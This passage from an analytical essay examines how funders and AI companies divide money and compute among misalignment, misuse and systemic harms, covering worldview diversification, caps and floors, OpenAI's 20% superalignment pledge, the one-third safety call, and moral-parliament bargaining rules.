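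By the same arithmetic, it is better to put everything into the best worldview once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky acknowledges that the argument works only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. In the invented AI fund, the expected loss from misalignment is 20 times that from systemic harms and 50 times that from misuse. If returns diminished at Karnofsky's rate at every level of spending, the best split would give misalignment 98% of the money. The logarithmic returns in the earlier sections diminish faster, so they gave it only 93%. Even faster diminishing returns would spread the money more evenly, but the risk with the largest expected loss would still get the most as long as the same curve applied to all three. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't justify a 15/25/60 split by a fund that believes its own probabilities.

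Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy on how to divide money among worldviews, was also skeptical of this argument. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that diminishing returns apply "much more within a worldview than across worldviews". Somebody who thinks the future is at least ten billion times larger than the present will prefer even a small chance of protecting it to helping people now, and if there is no such chance yet, can save the money until one appears. Diminishing returns did explain why Open Philanthropy worked on both AI and biosecurity. Cotra thought AI was probably the bigger problem, but that the last dollar spent on it would do less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity.

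Another reason is option value, since a funder with staff in several fields can move quickly if its opinions change. This is a reason for the AI fund to employ people who understand labor markets and surveillance even if its directors currently think misalignment matters most, and equally a reason for skeptics to keep a few misalignment researchers. But keeping that option doesn't take much money. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, helped by one to three colleagues, and expected additional staff to add much less in most cases. A team that size would cost a small fraction of the $60 million the fund spends on systemic harms.

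Karnofsky also wanted a funder to be able to learn from its results. He expected many of its bets to fail, and named AI risk as a cause where the funder would more likely than not have no impact. A funder that made only one such bet might never find out whether its judgment was good. Learning is a better argument than option value for spending on systemic harms, because a fund can often see within a few years whether a project to reduce algorithmic discrimination worked, but may never learn whether a project on misalignment prevented anything. Still, the lessons seem unlikely to be worth more than half the budget.

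### Arguments that reject a single standard

Coefficient Giving considers moral disagreement the strongest reason to diversify. It says there may be no neutral way to decide between people with different values, and no shared scale for measuring what they care about.

The Open Philanthropy update shows that, without a common scale, an expected-value calculation can give opposite results from the same beliefs, depending on the unit used. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken's life may be worth either 1% of a human life or nothing, and gives each view a 50% probability. If it measures value in human lives, a chicken's life is worth 0.5% of a human life on average, and chickens get most of the money because helping them is so cheap. If it measures value in chicken lives, a human life is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is also astronomical and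 humans get all the money. Karnofsky found measuring in human lives more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

Some disagreements about AI have this structure. People who want to protect democratic institutions and people who want to prevent deaths may have no agreed way to weigh one goal against the other. But misalignment and misuse both kill people, so the fund can compare them by expected deaths. People can disagree morally about how much worse extinction is than 80 million deaths, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Even if those generations count for nothing, the expected deaths from misalignment are 50 times those from misuse. Since the fund has a common scale for these two risks, this argument gives it no reason to keep $25 million for one and $15 million for the other.

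In a footnote to the 2018 update, Karnofsky treated factual disputes differently. Some people give animals no weight because they believe animals aren't conscious, and he regarded that belief as a factual claim. He thought the ordinary method of assigning probabilities and maximizing expected value would be appropriate for uncertainty of that kind. If so, it should also be appropriate for misalignment, where the main dispute is over how likely AI systems are to escape human control.

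Karnofsky's argument about method is more useful to critics of AI risk estimates. Some people doubt long-termism because they distrust speculative calculations about the far future. Karnofsky called it question-begging to settle their objection with a speculative calculation, because doing so assumes they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has adequate grounds for a 1% probability is an objection of this kind, and multiplying 1% by 8 billion doesn't answer it. A separate bucket would let a funder respect the objection without fully accepting it, but the funder would still have to decide how much of the budget to put in that bucket.

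The worldviews may also have some common scale. In 2023, the critique *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argued that the funder's animal grants did far more good than its grants for people. Emily Oehlsen, who led its work on global health and wellbeing, replied that each area had its own "bar" for funding and that the organization hadn't focused on comparing them. But she also said that its estimates put the gap within one order of magnitude, compared with the critique's three, and that this was within the margin of error. Making such an estimate requires some common scale, even if the organization doesn't trust it much. Oehlsen was unsure whether the funder should try to make the last dollar do equal good in both areas, as an expected-value maximizer would.

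Karnofsky also imagines people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows who will end up rich. They might agree that whoever becomes much richer will put some money into everyone's favorite cause. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich person could give away 90% of it and still do half as much good with the rest, while the others gain a great deal. This is a reasonable argument for a fund whose directors disagree about whether liberty matters more than survival. It is less convincing if they all want to prevent as many deaths as possible and disagree only about the odds, because each would then want the richest person to act on the best available estimate.

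Open Philanthropy's version of the agreement still depends on a probability. Its 2018 update describes a deal in which long-termist buckets get more money if the risk of permanent civilizational collapse within 100 years seems to rise above *X*%, and near-termist buckets get more if it seems to fall below *Y*%. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of a world where the biggest danger to humanity is an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. She said it would feel unfair for long-termists to keep a third of the money there, because they would have agreed in advance to give it up in a safe world in return for more in a dangerous one. By the same reasoning, she suggested that long-termists should get more if AI risk turned out to be larger, or easier to reduce, than expected.

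The difficulty is deciding what to compare the risk with. People negotiating in 1800 would have had very different expectations from the funder's staff in 2010. Cotra found the idea compelling but was wary of relying on it, and suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money this way.

A related principle in the update favors unusually good opportunities. Suppose cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while ordinary global health grants improve one year for every $500. Suppose also that $1 million for treating a rare disease would improve 2 million years of life, or two years per dollar. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky would still fund the treatment. By the same principle, the AI fund might pay for an exceptionally cheap way to screen synthetic DNA orders even if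 misalignment research had a higher expected value. The principle supports occasional exceptions like this, but it doesn't determine how much misuse should receive in a normal year.

Coefficient Giving rejects a common scale and concedes that "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard", which it calls an acceptable trade-off. This weakens the accusation that a small share implies a low probability. The figure of 1 in 8,000 for misalignment assumes that the fund was maximizing expected value, and a fund that openly follows several standards can reply that it wasn't. But that reply applies only to the split between buckets, because staff are supposed to maximize within each one.

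### Worldviews and risks

The funder's buckets also don't correspond to the three AI risks. Its Global Catastrophic Risk worldview covers both misalignment and biological attacks, and the staff have to divide the bucket between them. When asked whether the organization diversified within its main areas, for instance between people who expect powerful AI soon and people who expect it much later, Cotra said it had no firmly articulated divisions beyond its three worldviews. The size of a grant within a worldview could still depend on how quickly it produced feedback, how easily staff might be fooling themselves about it, or how much it resembled a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

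This makes a large difference to the invented fund. Suppose it sets aside $60 million for a worldview that puts the harms of ordinary AI use first, and $40 million for one that puts catastrophes first. The staff who spend the $40 million use the original numbers, so in their estimates misalignment accounts for 80 million of the 81.6 million expected deaths.

| How the fund divides $100 million | Misalignment | Misuse | Systemic harms |
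|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share for each risk | $15 million | $25 million | $60 million |
| A fixed share for each worldview | $39 million | $1 million | $60 million |
| Expected value throughout | $93 million | $2 million | $5 million |

Systemic harms get the same protection as before, but funding for work on misuse falls from $25 million to less than $1 million. A biosecurity researcher would be slightly better off if the fund dropped the worldview shares and maximized expected value.

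The directors might overrule the staff and insist on $15 million for misalignment and $25 million for misuse. If misuse has a 2% probability, that split implies a probability of about 1 in 8,300 for misalignment, almost the same as before. The directors would find this figure harder to explain away, because both risks are now in the bucket where the fund has promised to maximize expected value, and both losses are deaths. They could still argue that money does less to reduce misalignment or that other donors already cover it, but not that the two risks belong to incomparable moral outlooks.

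If the $60 million bucket's standard is simply to help people alive today, it should also spend heavily on misalignment, which would kill 8 billion of them. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that a near-termist who cares only about humans might still support some work on catastrophic risks. The bucket needs a different standard to keep its money for systemic harms. Its staff might value free institutions more than the number of lives saved, or refuse to act on speculative probabilities. In the second case, the fund is separating the buckets by a belief about evidence.

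### Where the weights come from

A fund that divides its money among worldviews must still decide how much each one gets. Open Philanthropy suggested dividing money roughly in proportion to the probability that one would endorse each worldview after extensive reflection. That probability concerns a whole worldview rather than a particular disaster.

Because worldviews include beliefs about facts, evidence about AI can also change the shares. Karnofsky's case for giving long-termists more than half the capital relied partly on the organization's views about advanced AI, which suggested that the present was an unusually good time to affect the long-run future. In 2016 he had thought it reasonable to put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10%, where "transformative" meant having effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this estimate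 was an important part of the case for working on AI risk. She studied how soon such systems might arrive when the funder was later deciding which worldviews and causes should grow, because this seemed the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget.

When a funder bases a share on credence in a worldview, its probability of catastrophe can be much higher than the previous section's formula suggests. Suppose the invented fund's directors give misalignment $15 million because they have 15% credence in a worldview that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they think the chance is zero if that worldview is wrong. Their overall probability is then 15% of 10%, or 1.5%. An outsider would be right to suspect that a probability lay behind the share, but would calculate it as 1 in 8,000, which is 1/120 of the directors' figure.

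These directors also ignore the size of the loss. If they learned that misalignment would kill a thousand times as many people, counting future generations, their 15% credence and $15 million would stay the same. Karnofsky thought a funder should give some weight to the stakes. He imagined a worldview with 20% credence that, if correct, offered opportunities 1,000 times as good as those of its rival. Allocating by credence alone would give it 20% of the money, while maximizing expected value with logarithmic returns would give it 99.6%. He expected to settle on a share between the two.

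A funder could try to keep factual estimates out of the weights by defining worldviews only by their values and having every bucket's staff use the same probabilities, including the probability of misalignment. But Open Philanthropy's actual worldviews are hard to separate this way. Cotra described its near-termists as people who cared about future generations in a commonsense way but were uncomfortable following a philosophical argument until it displaced every other goal. She compared the argument to a train to "crazy town" that they got off early. It would be difficult to say how much of that reluctance is moral and how much is doubt about the reasoning.

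In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Richard Chappell proposes three new buckets based more on disagreements about facts: reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and long shots with a very large potential impact. Each bucket's share of the money would depend partly on how much one trusts explicit expected-value estimates, and partly on how the value of improving human lives, including their effects on others, compares with the value of reducing suffering. He finds it more reasonable to be uncertain about these largely empirical questions than about whether animals or future people matter.

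This would suit the AI fund better than the existing worldviews do. Misalignment research would be a long shot, and Chappell suggests that pandemic preparedness might belong in an intermediate category, because it is more robust than work on AI risk but has a lower expected value. The fund would then have a reason to separate misuse from misalignment, but the reason would be how speculative the work is. That depends on how likely the work is to succeed and how much anyone can trust the estimate, so assigning projects to these categories would be hard without at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

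Coefficient Giving puts more weight on values, which it says "aren't empirical facts". People who have seen the same evidence can reasonably disagree about which kinds of good matter most, and more research won't settle the question. This argument is persuasive for chickens and humans, but it covers only part of the disagreement about misalignment, since two people who value lives the same way can still disagree about whether the probability is 1% or one in a million. The current statement also describes the catastrophic-risk worldview as concerned with "low-probability" events. That description wouldn't fit someone who thought misalignment had a 30% chance of happening, though they might want the same grants.

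The funder also has to decide which worldviews get a bucket. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that many ideas about doing good never get "in the door", such as the belief that charity should start with one's own community. Worldviews that do get in then have a claim to fair treatment from the others. A fund that admits worldviews on plausibility alone will give nothing to misalignment if it finds the case for it too implausible, however many people the catastrophe would kill. An expected-value maximizer would require a lower probability as the possible loss grew.

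## Caps and floors on what one risk may receive

A fund can compare all its projects by expected value and then set a cap or floor on what any one risk receives. This prevents nearly all the money from going to one risk, without dividing it among worldviews. The calculation determines the rest of the allocation, but somebody has to choose the limits in some other way.

### What a cap does to the budget

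Suppose the invented fund abandons its 15/25/60 split, maximizes expected value, and caps misalignment at 30%. Misalignment would get $93 million without the cap and gets $30 million with it. The other $70 million goes to misuse and systemic harms in proportion to their expected losses of 1.6 million and 4 million deaths, so misuse gets $20 million and systemic harms get $50 million.

With logarithmic returns, the good that the last dollar does is proportional to a risk's expected loss divided by the money it receives. This ratio is 80/30, or 2.67, for misalignment and 0.08 for each of the others (1.6/20 and 4/50), so the last dollar spent on misalignment does about 33 times as much expected good as the last dollar spent elsewhere. If doubling the money for a risk removes 1% of its expected loss, the capped budget leads to about 1.1 million more expected deaths than the uncapped one, and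 raising the cap by $1 million would prevent about 37,000 of them. Directors who believe their own estimates therefore need a strong reason to keep the cap.

The cap has no effect if the probability of misalignment is below 0.03%. At that probability, misalignment's expected loss is 2.4 million deaths and its uncapped share reaches 30%. If the directors believe the probability is higher, whether 1% or 30%, the fund still spends $30 million, as if the probability were 0.03%. The factor of 33 is the 1% the directors believe divided by the 0.03% they act on. Caps of other heights work the same way.

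| Cap on misalignment | Probability at which it binds | Good done by the last dollar on misalignment, relative to elsewhere, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.012% | 81 times |
| 30% | 0.03% | 33 times |
| 50% | 0.07% | 14 times |
| 90% | 0.63% | 1.6 times |

A fund can have both an entry threshold, which is the probability at which it starts to spend on a risk, and a cap, which sets the probability at which that spending stops growing. With the modified returns from the section on implied probabilities, and *a* still at $5 million, the fund would start spending on misalignment at a probability of 0.0035% and reach the 30% cap at 0.035%. New evidence about the probability would change the misalignment budget only within that tenfold range.

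Spending nothing on a risk suggests that the directors think its probability is below the entry threshold, but spending at the cap doesn't suggest that they think it is low. An outsider who applied the implied-probability formula to the fund's $30 million would get 0.03%, but could infer only that the directors think the probability of catastrophe is at least that high. They may think it is far higher. So people who use a cap can answer the charge that they secretly consider catastrophe improbable, provided they can explain why they have the cap.

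### Reasons for a cap

One reason to cap a risk's share is the fear of what philosophers call fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of a vast gain or loss, or a moral view one hardly believes, decide everything. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One room contains a person who will die without help, and there is a 50% chance that the other contains four people. Under utilitarianism, trying to save the four scores −1 and saving the one scores −2. Under a strict duty to help the person in plain danger, the same choices score −10,000 and −1,000. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in the duty, and it decides by expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of each option's scores weighted by those credences. The averages are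 about −101 for trying to save the four and −12 for saving the one, so the robot saves the one, as the view it hardly believes recommends.

Szabo and colleagues propose dropping extreme scores before averaging, or ranking options by their median score. They prove that the median method isn't fanatical at all. They apply it to moral theories, but it would be drastic for a fund that aims to prevent catastrophes. Misalignment has a 99% chance of killing nobody, so the median outcome contains no such catastrophe, and a fund that used only the median would spend nothing to prevent one.

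A cap is milder, but it is poorly suited to preventing fanaticism. It limits misalignment to 30% of effort whether the loss is 8 billion deaths at a probability of 1% or a trillion times larger at a probability indistinguishable from zero. Only the second case involves fanaticism in the usual sense. Acting on a 1% probability is ordinary, since people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in a given year.

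Distrust of one's own model is a better reason for a cap or floor. Open Philanthropy took seriously the distrust of speculation about the far future, partly because such speculation seemed to have a very poor track record, though it was still studying whether the record was really that poor. Its board members also felt that they would worry more about deceiving themselves if they didn't give a substantial share to conventional charity, but Karnofsky said he had no highly satisfying explanation of why that share seemed important.

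But ordinary doubt about an estimate doesn't lead to a 30% cap. Suppose the directors think there is a 50% chance that their model is worthless and misalignment is impossible. Their overall probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, but misalignment's share falls only from 93% to 88%. They would have to be 97% sure that the model was worthless for the share to fall to 30%.

A defender of the cap can repeat Karnofsky's point that a speculative calculation can't settle doubts about speculative calculations. The cap is then more like a bank's limit on lending to any one borrower, which applies even to borrowers who look safe, because the bank's assessment may be wrong. The comparison supports some limit but doesn't show that 30% is the right one. The model could also be wrong in the other direction. If the true probability is 10%, the cap does far more damage than the directors expect.

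Fairness to other claimants is a weaker reason for a cap. Open Philanthropy suggested imagining worldviews as agents with incompatible goals. A first attempt at fairness would then be to divide the money equally among them, though Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled". A cap applies fairness to risks rather than worldviews, but the same person can face several risks. Somebody who may lose a job to AI would also die in a misalignment catastrophe, and might well want the fund to concentrate on preventing the catastrophe.

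The cap also guarantees the other two risks 70% of the money between them, but it doesn't guarantee either one a minimum. If the estimated probability of misuse rose tenfold, misuse would get $56 million and funding for systemic harms would fall from $50 million to $14 million. A floor would protect that funding better.

### Limits inside the calculation

A fund can change the calculation instead of limiting the budget. It can use a bounded value function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be rated, or treat very small probabilities as zero.

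Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy suggested a simple bound, under which a near-termist might count benefits to future generations, but only up to something like 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. For the invented fund, this would cap the counted loss from any catastrophe at between 80 billion and 800 billion lives. Without a bound, the loss could be much larger. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance, easily over 10%, that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives implies. If the probability of misalignment were one in a quadrillion, it would still get 59% of the fund's money with a loss of that size, but only about one cent with the bound at 800 billion lives.

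The main objection is that people beyond the bound count for nothing. A future with 800 trillion good lives is then no better than one with 800 billion, so the fund wouldn't pay a dollar to turn the smaller future into the larger one, even if success were certain. Karnofsky acknowledged that his limit had the obvious drawback of leaving out important potential value. A gradual bound, where each additional life counts for slightly less, avoids this cutoff. But then the importance of saving someone depends on how many other people exist, even if they live in a distant century and have no connection to that person.

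A fund that ignores small probabilities still counts losses at their full size. If it ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, a risk of one in a quadrillion gets nothing, however many people it might kill. The main objection is that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe might consist of 200 scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and a different combination of company, year and kind of failure. A fund that assessed them separately would ignore them all, and so ignore a 1% chance that everyone dies. It could assess them together, but it would need a rule for which scenarios to group. Its spending would also jump from nothing to $12.5 million when the estimated probability rose to 1 in 10,000. And it would have openly adopted a probability below which it ignores a catastrophe, which people who use fixed shares or caps usually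 hope to avoid.

The table shows how much of the fund's money misalignment would get under each rule.

| Probability and loss | Expected value alone | 30% cap | Bound at 800 billion lives | Ignoring less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 8 billion deaths | 93% | 30% | 93% | 93% |
| 1%, a trillion times larger | almost 100% | 30% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| One in a million, 8 billion deaths | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% | nothing |
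| One in a quadrillion, a trillion times larger | 59% | 30% | about one cent | nothing |

At a probability of 1%, only the cap keeps misalignment's share small. To get the same 30% from a bound, the fund would have to count extinction as no worse than 240 million deaths, or three times as bad as the misuse catastrophe. So a funder who accepts the 1% can't defend a small share as a way to avoid fanaticism, because both changes to the calculation avoid it and would still give misalignment almost everything.

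### OpenAI's 20%

A floor raises a risk's share when the calculation, or the interests of the people in charge, would otherwise leave it with less. Some floors are meant to avoid budgets too small to be useful. Open Philanthropy thought that in some policy causes it might take about $20 million a year to attract the best staff and grantees. If that were true of misuse, the roughly $2 million it would get under the expected-value calculation might achieve very little, and the logarithmic formula would be wrong for small amounts.

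The best-known floors in AI protect safety work's share of a company's resources, not one risk's share of the safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on keeping AI systems much more capable than humans under control. According to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The announcement gave no calculation deriving the 20% from its goal and deadline.

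According to Quartz, one person told reporters that OpenAI had also never settled whether the team would get "20% each year for four years" or 5% a year. Either way, the promise was for a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and AI companies have been adding more very quickly. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, then by the start of the fourth year 20% of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total, and 5% would be about 0.6%. A floor defined as a fixed quantity can thus become negligible even if the company keeps its promise.

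OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept this commitment. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that its computing power never came close to the promised 20%, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for the specialized chips used to train and run AI. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Tech Brew, summarizing a later investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent, and Leike has also said that the company didn't keep the commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

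In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". This drops the reference to computing power already secured, which makes the floor higher. But it also replaces alignment research with any safety effort anywhere in the company, which makes the floor much easier to reach. (Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* embedded the post but reported the figure as "up to 20%", which would be a cap.)

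Two years later, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This monitoring tracks what models do and is separate from research into aligning them. If the same overhead applied to everything the company runs, monitoring would use about a sixth of all its computing power, and OpenAI could nearly satisfy Altman's version of the pledge without doing any alignment research.

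OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a different kind of commitment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development, and the company says it will pause training or hold back models when it needs more time to meet its standards.

### The call for one-third

The other prominent number is one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues, asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least that share of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024.

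The authors justify the number only briefly, by citing the stakes and saying that a third would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. They don't explain why the two amounts should be comparable. Elsewhere they give a reason to expect good returns from more money: researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the problems. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. If safety's share of budgets were the same, raising it to a third would mean multiplying the safety budget by between 11 and 33. The authors also admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, so they are unsure about responsiveness too.

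The one-third floor covers a wide range of work, including reducing bias, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A company could reach it while spending nothing on misalignment. Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between addressing present and future harms, partly because the solutions often overlap. That breadth may have helped 25 people agree on a number without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but it also means their floor doesn't specify how to divide money among the three risks.

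### What companies now spend

The available figures suggest that companies devote far less than a third of their resources to safety, although the figures cover only computing power, not whole budgets. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated about 6% of its research computing went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relied on best-effort labels, and safety's share of the company's total computing was smaller. Anthropic says it plans its computing power as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload, so an auditor would struggle to check a promised share.

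In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 additional employees would move to projects such as alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These changes are substantial, but they don't commit Anthropic to a minimum share for safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires monitoring and independent audits but, as Gan points out, reserves no computing power for safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share for safety research that companies carry out transparently. Such a minimum would be hard to enforce, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and a company could label that work as safety.

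A constant minimum may also be a poor way to schedule the work. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. There is a 75% chance that humanity loses control of AI during 18 months of rapid progress. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. A regulator lets safety research take computing power from serving customers, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during that period. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers that chance to 58%. Starting with more than a third of computing power in safety research and tapering to 5% by the midpoint of capability progress lowers it to 51%, with the same loss of value to customers, because what researchers learn early reduces all the later risk.

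The best schedule hardly depends on how dangerous AI is. If the initial probability is 25%, tapering is still best and lowers the risk to 14%. The regulator minimizes risk for a fixed sacrifice by customers, so reducing the danger by the same proportion throughout doesn't change which schedule is best. A government could therefore choose the timing of a safety floor without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, but it would still have to decide how much customers should give up. Gan sets that sacrifice at 11.5% as a policy choice, and someone who thought the probability was one in a million would be unlikely to ask for that much.

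## Shares bargained in a moral parliament

Somebody has to choose how high to set a cap, and the choice can't be derived from expected value. A moral parliament is an attempt to set the shares by a procedure instead, with delegates for rival moral views voting or bargaining over the budget. An organization whose staff disagree could actually hold such a parliament, but philosophers mostly use the idea to describe how one person who is unsure what matters might decide.

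### Voting with a lottery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In a short blog post in 2009, he proposed that people act on whatever their imaginary parliament would decide. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a later post that reprints his summary, calls the model under-specified. Newberry and Ord first set it out formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

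Newberry and Ord wanted to stop a majority from deciding everything, so they prefer proportional-chances voting, in which a random draw picks the winning option and each option's chance equals its share of the votes. Suppose the fund gives misalignment 15 of 100 seats, misuse 25 and systemic harms 60 (all the fund's numbers are invented for illustration). Under ordinary voting, the 60 delegates for systemic harms could take the whole $100 million. Under proportional-chances voting, if all the delegates vote to spend everything on their own risk, systemic harms have a 60% chance of getting all the money and a 40% chance of getting none.

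That prospect gives even the majority a reason to negotiate before the vote. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. Spending $60 million on systemic harms then does 77% as much good as spending the full $100 million, which is better than a 60% chance of the full amount. For misuse, $25 million does 50% as much good as the full budget, and for misalignment, $15 million does 39% as much. Every delegate would therefore rather vote for a 15/25/60 split than accept the draw.

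But they would also accept many other splits. The delegates for systemic harms gain from any deal that gives them more than $36 million. The threshold is $6.25 million for the misuse delegates and $2.25 million for the misalignment delegates. That leaves over half the budget to bargain over, and the voting rule doesn't determine how to divide it.

A real lottery could also pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote as if a draw will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they believe in the draw.

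Newberry and Ord illustrate the result with a woman choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that strictly bans pork. The view with the most credence favors pork pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and most would make some concession to avoid a random draw that might select the pie.

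### Rules that turn seats into money

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view with the most credence. With the seats above, systemic harms would get all $100 million. The result would be the same if systemic harms had 34 seats and misalignment and misuse had 33 each.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the rule that the firefighting robot followed, takes every view into account by averaging the views' scores. This requires a common scale, and the fund can use deaths. If returns are again logarithmic, each risk's share of the money is proportional to its seats multiplied by its expected loss. Misalignment has 15% of the seats and an expected loss of 80 million deaths, which gives 12 million. The figures for misuse and systemic harms are 0.4 million and 2.4 million. Misalignment therefore gets 81% of the money despite having the fewest seats,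 while misuse gets 3% and systemic harms get 16%.

If every dollar does as much good as the last, a donor who maximizes the average value across moral views, weighted by her credence in each, will give everything to one cause. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor with 60% credence that deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view that reverses the ratio. The average is highest when she spends all her money on deworming. They think she should split it 60/40, and point out that Coefficient Giving's main donors already seem to divide billions of dollars roughly this way.

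Approval voting lets delegates support any number of budgets, and the budget with the most approvals wins. In the version that Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes, delegates approve a budget if it does at least 80% as much good, by their own standard, as their ideal one. With square-root returns and delegates who care only about their own risk, each delegation needs at least 64% of the money to go to its risk. No budget can satisfy two delegations, so any budget that gives systemic harms $64 million or more wins with 60 votes. If delegates settled for half as much good as their ideal, each delegation would need only 25% of the money, and a budget of 25/25/50 would get all 100 votes. The shares therefore depend heavily on the approval threshold, which someone has to choose.

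A moral marketplace gives each view a part of the budget in proportion to its credence and lets the delegates trade. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) and Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* each present a version, and Plant and Lloyd later developed the idea further with Kaczmarek. If nobody can gain from a trade, each delegate spends their own part and the fund's split is 15/25/60, so the marketplace is then worldview diversification with credences as the shares.

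Nash bargaining is more general. It measures each side's gain from a proposed agreement relative to the disagreement point, which is what that side would get if the talks failed, and picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the gains. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a weighted version that raises each gain to the power of the credence in that side's moral view, which gives more credible views more bargaining strength.

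### Why the probabilities drop out

Suppose that the delegates for each risk value only work on that risk, that every dollar they get does as much good as the one before, and that nobody gets anything without an agreement. Write *w*ᵢ for a delegation's share of the seats, *x*ᵢ for the money its risk receives, and *v*ᵢ for the good it thinks a dollar does. Its gain from an agreement is *v*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ. Maximizing the weighted product of the gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, each multiplied by its weight:

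Σ *w*ᵢ × log(*v*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ) = Σ *w*ᵢ × log(*v*ᵢ) + Σ *w*ᵢ × log(*x*ᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the same for every budget, so only the second one matters. Moving a dollar from risk *j* to risk *i* adds *w*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ to it and subtracts *w*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ. At the best budget these amounts are equal for every pair of risks, so money is proportional to seats. Since the weights add up to 1,

*x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × budget.

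Seats of 15/25/60 therefore give shares of 15/25/60. The term *v*ᵢ, which includes the probability of misalignment, the loss and the responsiveness, has dropped out, so the split is the same whether that probability is 1%, 50% or one in a million.

The remaining sum, Σ *w*ᵢ × log(*x*ᵢ), has the same form as the one an expected-value maximizer would maximize under logarithmic returns, except that the weights are seats rather than expected losses. Someone who sees only the budget therefore can't tell which process produced it. Applying the implied-probability formula to this parliament would give a 1 in 8,000 chance of misalignment, as it did for the original fund, although that probability played no part in the parliament's decision.

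Kaczmarek and colleagues consider Nash bargaining's insensitivity to the size of the stakes a strength. They imagine a donor who is almost sure that she should pay for malaria nets, but has a tiny credence in a religion according to which saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness could direct all her money to the religion. Under Nash bargaining, multiplying all of one view's values by ten or a trillion doesn't change the result, so a view gets no extra influence from higher stakes.

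For the AI fund, however, this protection has a drawback. A claim that misalignment is ten times more likely also multiplies the value of every misalignment dollar by ten, so it doesn't change the allocation either. The delegates who make the claim get the same $15 million whether they have exaggerated the danger or discovered that it is greater than anyone thought.

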